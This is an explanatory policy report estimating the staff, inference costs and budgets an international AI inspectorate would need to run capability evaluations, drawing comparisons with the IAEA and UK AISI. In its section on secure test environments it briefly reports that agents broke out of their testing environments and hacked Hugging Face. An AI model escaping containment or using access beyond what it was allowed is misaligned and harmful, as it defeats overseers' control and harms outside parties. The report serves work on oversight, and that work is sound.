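# How Many Staff and How Much Money an International AI Inspectorate Would Need to Test Models

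## What capability testing involves and what has to be paid for

A capability evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, especially dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without people. Developers run these evaluations on their own models before release. A few governments have also set up institutes to run them, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since 2023, academics, company heads and political leaders have proposed an international inspectorate that would test models on behalf of the states that join an agreement. Many of them would base it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

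No international AI inspectorate exists, so any estimate of its staff and budget has to start from the work a test involves and what each part costs.

### Who has proposed an inspectorate

Belfield (2024) sets out one of the more detailed plans in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced ("frontier") models, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared access to the technology. He expects it to grow in five phases. National institutes first evaluate models and then pool their methods, which governments turn into common standards at AI summits. Compliance monitoring comes next, followed by trial inspections of data centres. Belfield contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as international aviation bodies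 do. An agency that checks whether a country regulates well needs far fewer testers than one that examines companies and their models.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is more specific about who does the testing. Its Article XIII lets a technical body require evaluations of models that developers have trained within the treaty's limits. The body's officials would run the tests at its own facilities or at monitored computing clusters. It could give member states a summary of the results, but no state would gain access to another's models without the owner's consent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Robinson (2025) in which the United Nations would convene an agency and the United States and China would negotiate a first version of it by 2028.

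In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by September 22 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists asked for a body with a narrower role, overseeing containment standards and keeping a registry of security incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

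The heads of AI companies disagree about what form an oversight body should take. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum in the style of the IAEA, Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a US federal agency with the power to block a release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under government oversight, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. PYMNTS reported that Altman told G7 leaders the forum should provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks".

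Some officials also oppose global governance or control of AI. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, has himself come out against global control of AI (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). The UN has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a governance dialogue, but the General Assembly founded them to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). On November 23, 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following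 year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

These proposals range from a forum that agrees on testing standards to an agency with its own laboratories. The forum could manage with a small secretariat. Staffing and funding needs are hard to estimate only for a body like the one in the draft treaty, whose own officials do the testing.

### Data centres, safeguards and capabilities

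Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often combine jobs that need different staff. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, separates two of them. Data centre inspectors would make sure that no chips go missing and that nobody steals a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Auditors would examine the AI systems themselves against safety and security standards. Inspecting data centres is closer to what the IAEA does, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses which of 24 IAEA verification tools might carry over to AI.

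Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI model's abilities have no equivalent physical quantity, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). This matters for staffing because the paper concludes that someone verifying an AI capability, unlike a nuclear inspector, must be as capable as the thing under inspection.

Testing a model's safeguards is another separate job. Safeguards here are the trained refusals, filters and account checks that keep users away from a dangerous ability, though the IAEA uses the word for its inspection regime. A safeguards test measures how hard it is to get past these barriers, while a capability evaluation measures the abilities themselves. For capability evaluations, testers therefore often ask the developer for a version of the model that does not refuse. Both kinds of test can involve red teaming, in which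 people or programs act as an adversary to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards. An inspectorate might well do all of this work, but each kind needs its own budget line, and the costs below cover only capability evaluations.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an inspectorate wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help.

The inspectorate first has to agree on terms of access with the developer. They settle whether testers will use the model over the internet or receive its weights, whether testers will get a version without refusals, how much they may use it, and what they may publish. They also set the testing window, which is the time between first access and the date the findings are due. Agreeing on these terms takes time from lawyers and security staff as well as researchers. Access can also depend on governments. Reuters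 reported that on October 11, 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on US laboratories giving UK AISI early access to models.

Testers next need a secure environment, a closed set of computers in which the model can attack imitation targets and nothing else. This takes hardware and expert hours to build and guard. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models acting on their own over many steps) broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the UN scientific panel's account, as summarised by the Center on International Cooperation. In the October letter, scientists called for advanced models to be cut off from outside networks at first. An inspectorate that accepted this standard would have to pay for isolated machines, and possibly for hosting the weights.

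The testers then choose or build a test suite, which is a collection of tasks with their scoring rules and the computer environments they run in. A single network break-in task might need a dozen simulated machines, a planted weakness, a hidden file that proves success, and a check that the task can be solved. Someone should also measure how well and how fast people do the same task, because a score of 40% is hard to interpret without this human baseline. Choosing an existing suite takes days, but building one takes a great deal of expert time, and the experts have to know both the field under test and the software. A suite can be used to test several models, so the cost formula needs a separate term for building it.

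Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and the means to act over many steps. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed once it can run commands, keep notes and retry. Elicitation requires expert hours and inference (running the model), as well as hardware if the testers train the model further. It has no clear stopping point, because a low score may reflect the testers' skill as much as the model's limits. The draft treaty's explanatory notes raise the possibility that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on a critical measure.

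Once the scaffold is ready, testers run the attempts, each of which is one run of one model on one task, from start to score. Nearly all the cost of this step is inference, which developers usually price by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Testers repeat each task because a model's behavior varies between attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 92% chance in fifty. The fifty-attempt figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry at little expense.

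The same arithmetic limits what failure can prove. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 3% takes a hundred failures in a row, at ten times the inference cost, and the result still holds only for that task and that scaffold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* states that evaluations can test for the presence of a capability but cannot prove its absence.

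After the runs, someone has to read the logs, which record everything the model wrote, the commands it gave and the results. The logs can show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it refused, ran out of tokens or met a broken server. They can also show that it succeeded only because it found the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove. Reading them takes expert hours, or inference if another model does a first pass. Experts also have to check doubtful scores by hand, because an automatic rule can reject a valid solution or accept a false one. When these checks turn up errors, the team often has to repair tasks and run them again.

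Finally, the team writes up what it tested, how hard it tried, what the model did and how certain the result is. This also takes experts' time, and more of it than an ordinary research report would. The signatories of the September call want an institution that can convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, so a government or developer with a great deal at stake may dispute the result line by line.

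### The cost formula

The costs of these steps fall into four terms:

Cost per evaluation = (expert hours × all-in hourly cost) + (tasks × attempts per task × inference cost per attempt) + hardware and security + (cost of building the test suite ÷ number of models it serves before it wears out)

The all-in hourly cost is the total cost of employing someone, including salary, benefits, offices and administration, divided by the hours they work. Expert hours in the first term include all work on a particular model, from negotiating access to issuing the finding. Trial runs during elicitation count as attempts. A test suite stops being useful when models score too high on it to be told apart (saturation) or when its answers leak into training data.

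The table applies the formula to one evaluation. All its figures are invented, and chosen to be round.

| Term | Working | Suite serves ten models | Suite serves three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 500 hours × $150 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Inference | 100 tasks × 10 attempts × $20 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hardware and security | fixed sum | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Share of test suite | $600,000 ÷ 10 or ÷ 3 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
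| Total | | $180,000 | $320,000 |

When the suite serves ten models, expert hours are the largest item. When it serves three, building it accounts for more than 60% of the bill for the same evaluation. With these numbers, expert hours and suite construction cost the same at eight models. Inference stays small in both columns only because an attempt costs $20. At $200, which is conceivable for a task that takes an agent many hours, inference would cost $200,000 and match the suite even in the three-model case.

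If automated testers (AI agents that set up, run, vary or score tests of another model) cut the 500 expert hours to 100, they would save $60,000, before subtracting the cost of the agents' own inference. That is a third of the total in the ten-model case and less than a fifth in the three-model case.

The effect on staff is larger. If the whole $600,000 pays for people at the same hourly rate, building the suite takes 4,000 hours. Each evaluation then needs 900 hours of human work if the suite serves ten models. If it serves three, each needs about 1,830 hours, or roughly one full-time equivalent (one person working full time for a year). This kind of automation cuts these figures to 500 and about 1,430 hours, and in each case all but 100 of those hours go into building tests.

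### Two answers to the staffing question

On one view, automation would let a small staff do the testing. AI agents would handle the scaffolds, attempts, logs and most of the scoring, while a few dozen specialists supervised them and signed the findings. Brundage points out that as AI grows more capable and dangerous, inspectors will also have more capable "AI auditors" to help them, but he adds that nobody knows how far such automation can go or for which risks. In the three-model case, a small staff would be enough only if agents also did much of the work of building test suites, which takes most of the hours.

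The rival view is that automation moves the shortage to test design. Running a test comes to cost little, but people must still decide which abilities matter, judge whether a task measures them, and check whether automated scores are right. Better models also saturate tests sooner, so the last term of the formula grows as the first shrinks. Belfield expected international oversight to focus on five to ten companies, each with one or two frontier training runs a year. If that meant ten models a year and each suite served only three of them, the inspectorate would need more than three new suites a year in every field it covered.

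The claim that a verifier must match the capability of the model under test partly supports both sides. It favors using AI testers, because human inspectors may not keep up. But an inspectorate would probably have to get its strongest AI testers from the companies it inspects, and it would need people who could tell when those testers were wrong. Which side is closer to the truth depends on how many hours of expert work remain once agents run the tests, how much human work goes into a new test suite, and how many models each suite can be used to test.

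## Staff and budgets of existing inspectorates and AI institutes

The staff and budget figures that inspectorates and AI institutes publish give a first idea of how large an AI inspectorate might be. The staff totals are easy to misread because they include many people who never carry out an inspection or run a test.

### The IAEA's safeguards department

The IAEA had 2,562 staff in 2024, but most of them worked on things other than inspections, such as reactor safety, cancer treatment and farming. Its Department of Safeguards, which carries out the inspections, is the part to compare with an AI inspectorate. In 2023 the department had 848 staff, €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions, according to the IAEA.

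Only about a third of these people regularly carry out inspections. The IAEA refers to a "core group of over 275 inspectors", and an IAEA bulletin that puts the whole department at around 870 people says about 275 are regularly sent into the field. Press figures can be higher, such as the 350 given in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, from the German technology site heise online. The two counts may cover different people, since an inspector needs a formal designation and some of those who hold one may work mainly at headquarters.

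*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists a regular operating budget of €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. Capital items and work that the regular budget does not cover bring the planned total to €223.7 million. About €51 million of that total, or 23%, depends on voluntary contributions. The original proposal would have raised the budget for the whole agency by 3.8% a year to keep up with prices, but member states agreed to no increase. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about 2% between 2023 and 2024. An AI inspectorate funded the same way could have its budget frozen in a year when testing became more expensive.

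The department's 2023 funding works out to about €224,000 per member of staff, €61,000 per verification and €13,000 per day in the field. These averages cover everything the department does, including laboratories and software, so one extra inspection would cost less than the average.

Salaries and benefits take 74% of the whole IAEA's operating budget, and equipment and intangible assets such as software take 4%. An AI inspectorate would probably spend a larger share on machines, since it would have to pay for inference as well as staff. But the yearly figure understates how much equipment nuclear inspectors rely on. In June 2025 the safeguards department's asset registry listed about 55,600 items that had cost more than €259 million, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Their total cost exceeds the department's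 planned spending for 2026.

The table shows the workload for the two most recent years for which field days have been published. A verification can be a routine inspection, a check that a plant matches its declared design, or a visit under the wider access rights that some states have granted. The locations include nuclear plants and smaller sites that hold some nuclear material.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
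|---|---|---|
| In-field verifications | 3,136 | 3,155 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 14,777 |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,367 | 1,388 |
| Field days per location | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Field days per inspector, if there are 275 | 52 | 54 |
| Field days per inspector, if there are 350 | 41 | 42 |

In 2025 the number of verifications fell to nearly 3,000, in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each verification took as long as in 2024, inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field that year, or 40 to 51 days per inspector.

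### Where the rest of an inspector's year goes

A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, so inspectors spend roughly a fifth to a quarter of their working time in the field. The true share is probably a little lower, because the 2023 total may include weekends during long trips. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, described the total as calendar days, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

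Much of the department's other work is deciding what to inspect and what the results mean. For each state, a group of specialists works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. It gives more attention to routes that the state could complete within two years or that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. It then chooses the checks, sets their frequency and writes a plan for the year. Several levels of management and a committee review the overall approach before the head of the department approves it. In the year to June 2025, the department wrote new approaches for three states and updated those for twelve more, according to the IAEA.

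Staff also compare states' declarations with laboratory results, satellite images, trade records and public sources. They review footage from the IAEA's surveillance cameras, which numbered 1,359 at 231 facilities in 2024. At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, they use statistics to check whether the amounts going in, coming out and remaining in stock agree. Other committees later examine whether the year's inspections met their goals.

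New inspectors also take a six-month introductory course of ten modules, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. The department ran 47 different courses for its staff that year, some more than once. Member states made working nuclear sites available for many of the courses.

The IAEA has automated part of its inspection work. By the end of 2024, equipment at 167 facilities was sending data to the agency without an inspector collecting it. The agency has approved image-recognition software for seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially cuts the time inspectors spend reviewing camera footage. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. Site visits stayed at around 3,000 a year over the same period.

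This is weak evidence about how automation would affect an AI inspectorate's staffing, because the IAEA's workload was growing and the agency might have needed many more people without the equipment. But it does show that automatic data collection can still leave people with a lot of planning and interpretation to do. The department employs about two other people for every inspector it regularly deploys.

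The IAEA also gets a good deal of help from people who are not on its payroll. It sends samples to 26 qualified laboratories in member states and the European Commission as well as to its own, and 24 support programmes provide equipment, expertise and places to train. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep its own staff small by having national institutes build or run some of its tests, though states would still need to employ the people who do that work.

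### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It is smaller than the IAEA, with about 100 inspectors and a total budget of around €80 million in recent years. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of states' declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023, and they visit chemical plants to check that production matches what governments have reported.

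The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years of service. With 100 inspectors, this means replacing at least 14 a year, even if nobody leaves early. If each replacement needed six months of training, as at the IAEA, the organisation would lose about seven staff-years annually, or 7% of its inspection capacity, not counting the trainers' time.

An AI inspectorate would have some reason to copy the seven-year limit. Testers who return to industry or research keep their skills current, and turnover makes it harder for a few long-serving officials to become too close to the companies they inspect. The drawback is that the inspectorate loses people who know why a test has a certain scoring rule, or which results turned out to be wrong. The limit would hardly matter for now, since UK AISI is only about three years old, and testers would probably leave for competing job offers long before reaching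 it.

### UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

UK AISI is the closest thing to a working AI inspectorate. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, but it has no power to demand access to them. Besides testing models, it studies safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control, funds outside research, and maintains Inspect, a free software framework that other organisations use to run evaluations.

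UK AISI's budget of £66 million comes to about £660,000 for each technical employee, if it has 100 of them. Even assuming each costs £200,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the total would be £20 million, or 30% of the budget. The remaining £46 million would have to cover other staff, computing, grants and contracts. The IAEA spends its money very differently. An estimate for an AI inspectorate that only multiplied headcount by salary would leave out most of a budget like UK AISI's.

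In the United States, CAISI has about $15 million for 2026 and less than a third of UK AISI's staff. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, it has perhaps 30. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency for measurement and standards. Besides testing models, it writes guidance and works on standards. An institute this small can test some important models, but it would struggle to test every new one for every dangerous ability, particularly when several companies release models in the same month.

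The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so its headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test models. That year the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety. Five of the six contracts covered specific risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents.

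Buying evaluations can be quicker than hiring a full team, and contractors do not have to fit a civil service pay scale. At €200,000 per staff-year, €9.08 million would pay for about 45 staff-years, or fewer if the money also had to cover computing. The AI Office would still need its own staff to specify the tests, notice poor ones and defend the findings if a company disputed them. An international inspectorate would face a further problem, because many of the best contractors also work for AI developers.

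### Staff-years per model at UK AISI

UK AISI's figures give a rough estimate of the work each model requires. If the institute had employed 100 technical staff for the about 25 months from November 2023 to December 2025, they would have worked 208 staff-years, or 6.9 for each of 30 models.

This is an upper limit on the technical work that UK AISI put into testing a model, mainly because the institute grew over the period and did not have 100 technical staff from the start. Also, most of its staff do research or build tests, so they spend little or no time on a particular model. The table shows how much these two factors could matter, assuming for illustration a starting headcount of 20 and a one-third share.

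| Assumption | Total staff-years | Staff-years per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 technical staff throughout | 208 | 6.9 |
| Steady growth from 20 to 100 | 125 | 4.2 |
| The same growth, with a third of time spent on particular models | 42 | 1.4 |

The published figures, "more than 30" models and "over 100" technical staff, are rounded. A higher number of models would lower the result, while a higher number of staff would raise it. The staff figure also excludes managers, lawyers, security staff and any outside specialists. The models surely did not all receive the same treatment, but a quick run of existing tests and a long examination each count as one model.

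The same method gives an upper limit on spending per model. At £66 million a year, UK AISI would have spent about £137.5 million over 25 months, or £4.6 million per model. This figure also overstates the cost of testing, because part of the money goes to research and grants unrelated to any single model.

An inspectorate could omit much of UK AISI's general research, but not its test building. The 1.4 staff-years in the last row would be enough only if someone else supplied ready-to-use tests. If the inspectorate had to build its own, the figure would fall between 1.4 and the 6.9 staff-years in the first row, depending on how much of the institute's research goes into new tests. It could even exceed 6.9, because a more demanding inspectorate might need more effort than UK AISI has spent, especially if its findings could block a release.

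### The pay gap

Inspectors at international bodies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year. The IAEA's 2026 operating budget suggests that this range is realistic. It includes €324.1 million for salaries and benefits, or about €127,000 for each of the agency's 2,562 staff. The real average is somewhat higher, because extra contributions pay for some of these posts, but it includes benefits as well as salary.

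Senior AI engineers can earn several times as much. In 2025, leading developers commonly advertised base salaries of more than $300,000 for experienced research engineers, plus company shares. An inspectorate would want to hire the same people, because testing a frontier model takes much of the same knowledge as building one.

Raising the pay of 100 testers from $105,000, the middle of the inspectors' range, to $300,000 would cost $19.5 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget and about a quarter of UK AISI's. For a well-funded inspectorate, the pay scale would be a bigger obstacle than the money. International organisations generally pay staff by grade, and governments may not accept a tester who earns far more than the head of the department. The founding agreement could exempt technical posts from the normal scale, or the inspectorate could borrow staff from national institutes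 and companies, though borrowing from companies would create a conflict of interest.

UK AISI's experience suggests that a public body can recruit without matching industry pay. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier AI company, and it still hired more than 100 technical staff. Some people will accept lower pay to work in public service, get early access to unreleased models, or do work they could not do elsewhere. Retention matters as much as recruitment, because a tester who leaves after 18 months may take with them most of the working knowledge of a test suite.

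An international body would find recruitment harder than UK AISI does. The IAEA's safeguards staff came from 95 countries in 2023, and states would probably expect a similar spread in an AI inspectorate. But people with experience of frontier models are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The inspectorate would therefore have to train many of its own staff, as the IAEA does. In 2024 the IAEA began a programme to find candidates for up to 20 junior technical posts, and had to seek outside funding for them. Junior testers could run established evaluations fairly soon, but designing new ones takes experience, so a few senior people would have to do that while training the others.

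### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A nuclear inspector usually starts with a figure declared by the operator, such as the number of fuel assemblies in a store. The inspector counts the assemblies, measures some of them with an approved instrument, examines the seals and compares the results with the declaration. Samples go to laboratories that take part in regular comparison exercises, so the agency knows how far their results can differ. Another inspector who followed the same procedure should reach the same conclusion.

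The IAEA counts nuclear material in an agreed unit, the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a bomb possible. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The agency had 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards in 2024.

An AI tester often has to invent the measurement first. Suppose the question is whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Developers can't declare a quantity for the tester to confirm, so the tester has to decide what counts as help, turn that into tasks that are safe to run, find out how people manage without the model, and persuade others that the result is meaningful. Two competent teams could make different choices at each step and reach different answers about the same model.

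This difference affects how many people an inspectorate needs. In 2024 the IAEA verified about 25,800 seals and similar devices. Engineers design a seal once and inspectors can then check thousands of them in the same way, so the design adds very little to the cost of each check. When an AI test suite serves only three or ten models, each model bears a much larger share of the design cost.

Even the IAEA needs years to standardise a method. In 2019 it began a project to make its plans for different states more consistent, which it completed in 2023, and it settled the written procedure in 2024. By June 2025 it had applied the new method to 45 states. Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for this to be worthwhile, but if an AI inspectorate took five years over a testing procedure, the procedure would be several generations of models out of date when it was finished.

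The IAEA's search for hidden nuclear activities resembles AI testing more closely than its checks of declared material do. The agency has no declared number to confirm, and it must look for signs of something that may not exist, as an AI tester must when trying to show that a model lacks an ability. In 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61 that had granted it wider access, the IAEA explained that it could conclude this only about declared material because its evaluation was still going on. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) again listed 75 states with the conclusion covering all nuclear material, and 63 still under evaluation. A department of more than 800 people can therefore spend years on such a question without settling it.

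Staff are also of little use without access. In 2025 the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, and the European Union blamed Iran's lack of cooperation. The agency carried out no inspections in North Korea in 2024 because it could not enter the country's nuclear sites. AI testers face a similar problem when a developer withholds a model or a government blocks access, as the US government did with UK AISI until October 2026.

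The IAEA's and UK AISI's records give very different staff estimates for an AI inspectorate. The IAEA had 848 safeguards staff for 1,367 locations in 2023, or about 0.6 per location. If ten new models a year needed the same effort as ten nuclear locations, six people could test them. At UK AISI's ceiling of 6.9 staff-years per model, ten models would need 69 technical staff. The lower estimate depends on tests already existing and rarely changing, which is roughly true of nuclear measurements but clearly untrue of AI tests. UK AISI's record is therefore the better starting point, although it doesn't separate the time spent running tests from the time spent inventing them.

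## Inference and computing bills from automated test runs

UK AISI probably spends more than half its budget on things other than technical staff, including computing. Published bills for automated test runs suggest how much an inspectorate might spend on computing. Running one model through one test has usually cost less than a specialist's monthly salary, but the bill can grow many times over depending on how often testers repeat each task, which scaffold they choose and how many tokens they let the model use.

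### Bills for past test runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that compares AI agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine tests, for a total of 21,730 attempts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The cost averaged about $1.84 per attempt and about $490 to run one model on one test. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

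Costs varied widely around that average. One run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model and scaffold. MLE-bench runs an agent on 75 machine-learning competitions, with a graphics processor (GPU) for 24 hours in each. Renting the GPUs costs about $2,700, and the model's tokens bring the total to about $5,500. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 a run, including $1,320 for a second model to grade the work. With a more expensive grader, the grading alone would cost about $16,600, more than all the attempts.

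The MLE-bench and PaperBench bills are for OpenAI's 2024 o1 models, and the highest GAIA bill is for a 2025 model, but tests in 2026 set much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, which the research organisations Epoch AI and METR released this year, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251, according to Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026). Epoch and METR believe the same job would take a person between two and 17 weeks. One attempt at one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many older software tests limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

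| Test | Age of the figures | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, average of nine tests | Mostly 2025 models | $1.84 |
| MLE-bench | 2024 model | about $73 |
| PaperBench | 2024 model | about $475 |
| UK AISI cyber tasks | Published March 2026 | about $10 |
| MirrorCode, one solved task | 2026 | $251 |
| MirrorCode, one of the largest tasks | 2026 | $2,600 |

The low UK AISI figure shows that a recent test doesn't have to be expensive. The tasks in that test are shorter than MirrorCode's and don't require the model to train other models on rented GPUs.

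### Repeated attempts

HAL's $40,000 paid for one run of each model on each test. Eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000, and eight runs of a single agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

The extra runs are worth paying for because agents are erratic. On τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, an agent would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks. The 25% figure means that agents solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and inspectors cannot tell which are which from a single attempt.

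Repeated runs matter even more when a single success would be alarming. UK AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and the model succeeded in three (UK AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). If the true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, and five attempts would miss it 17% of the time.

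### Scaffolds

The choice of scaffold can change the bill more than repetition does. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Paying more does not reliably produce a higher score. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% and cost $1,577, while another scored 42% and cost $171.

An inspectorate has a harder choice than a company buying an agent, which would take the cheaper option. The inspectorate needs to know what a determined attacker could get from the model, and the best scaffold for one model may be a poor one for the next. It can limit the expense by trying several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and using only the best for the full test, as METR does. If the practice tasks make up a tenth of the suite, trying five scaffolds of similar cost adds about half the cost of one full run,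 whereas running the whole suite with all five would add the cost of four more full runs.

### Token budgets

Testers also decide how many tokens a model may use before they stop an attempt. UK AISI limits attempts at its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens when comparing models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit understates their ability. For simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve with more.

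In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran seven tests with compute limits ten to a thousand times higher than published tests usually allow, and gave each model at least five attempts per task. The last column of the table multiplies these limits by the number of tasks and by five attempts.

| Test | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Most tokens one model could use |
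|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 2.5 billion |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 0.6 billion |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 10 million | 5 billion |
| TerminalBench (software) | 86 | 10 million | 4.3 billion |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 30 million | 15 billion |
| UK AISI short cyber tasks | 71 | 50 million | 17.8 billion |
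| The Last Ones (simulated network) | 1 | 100 million | 0.5 billion |

Larger token budgets reveal abilities that a smaller test would miss. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that one recent model could reliably handle from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. Medicine was an exception, since every model stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual budget.

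Actual bills are far lower than they would be if every attempt ran to its token limit, because many attempts end early. At a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt, and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Many short attempts cannot always replace one long attempt, even if they use the same number of tokens. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long attempt. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But an average of 5% can also come from a few tasks that the model always solves and many that it never solves in so short a run, and repeating the attempts would not change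 either result. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting computer environment, as it would in a cyberattack.

Longer tasks will need much larger budgets. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The institute has tested this relationship only for cyber and software tasks, and results vary a good deal around the trend.

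### Reporting scores against spending

A single number is a poor way to report a score that depends on how much the testers spent. In a July 2026 note, METR treats a model's score as a curve, *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount spent on the attempt, and compares several ways of summarising the curve.

Testers usually report the score at a fixed amount of spending. This works well if the score levels off early, but it misses later gains if the score is still rising. Testers can instead keep spending until the score levels off and report that score, although some scores never level off within any affordable budget. They can also report the cost of reaching a chosen score or, where more spending keeps helping, how much the score improves with each doubling of the budget.

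The most useful measure for an inspectorate would be the cost of reaching a chosen score. If a model can break into a test network for $200, governments can judge how many attackers could afford it, and they can update the figure as prices fall. If a model never reaches the score, there is no cost to report, so the inspectorate would have to state the largest budget it tried and whether the score was still rising. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would use to identify when more spending has stopped revealing harder tasks that a model can solve.

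METR's practice shows why total bills are hard to find. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for its costs, METR explained that its headline results measure the best a model can do regardless of expense. It keeps running a model until performance levels off, so its spending does not measure what the task requires.

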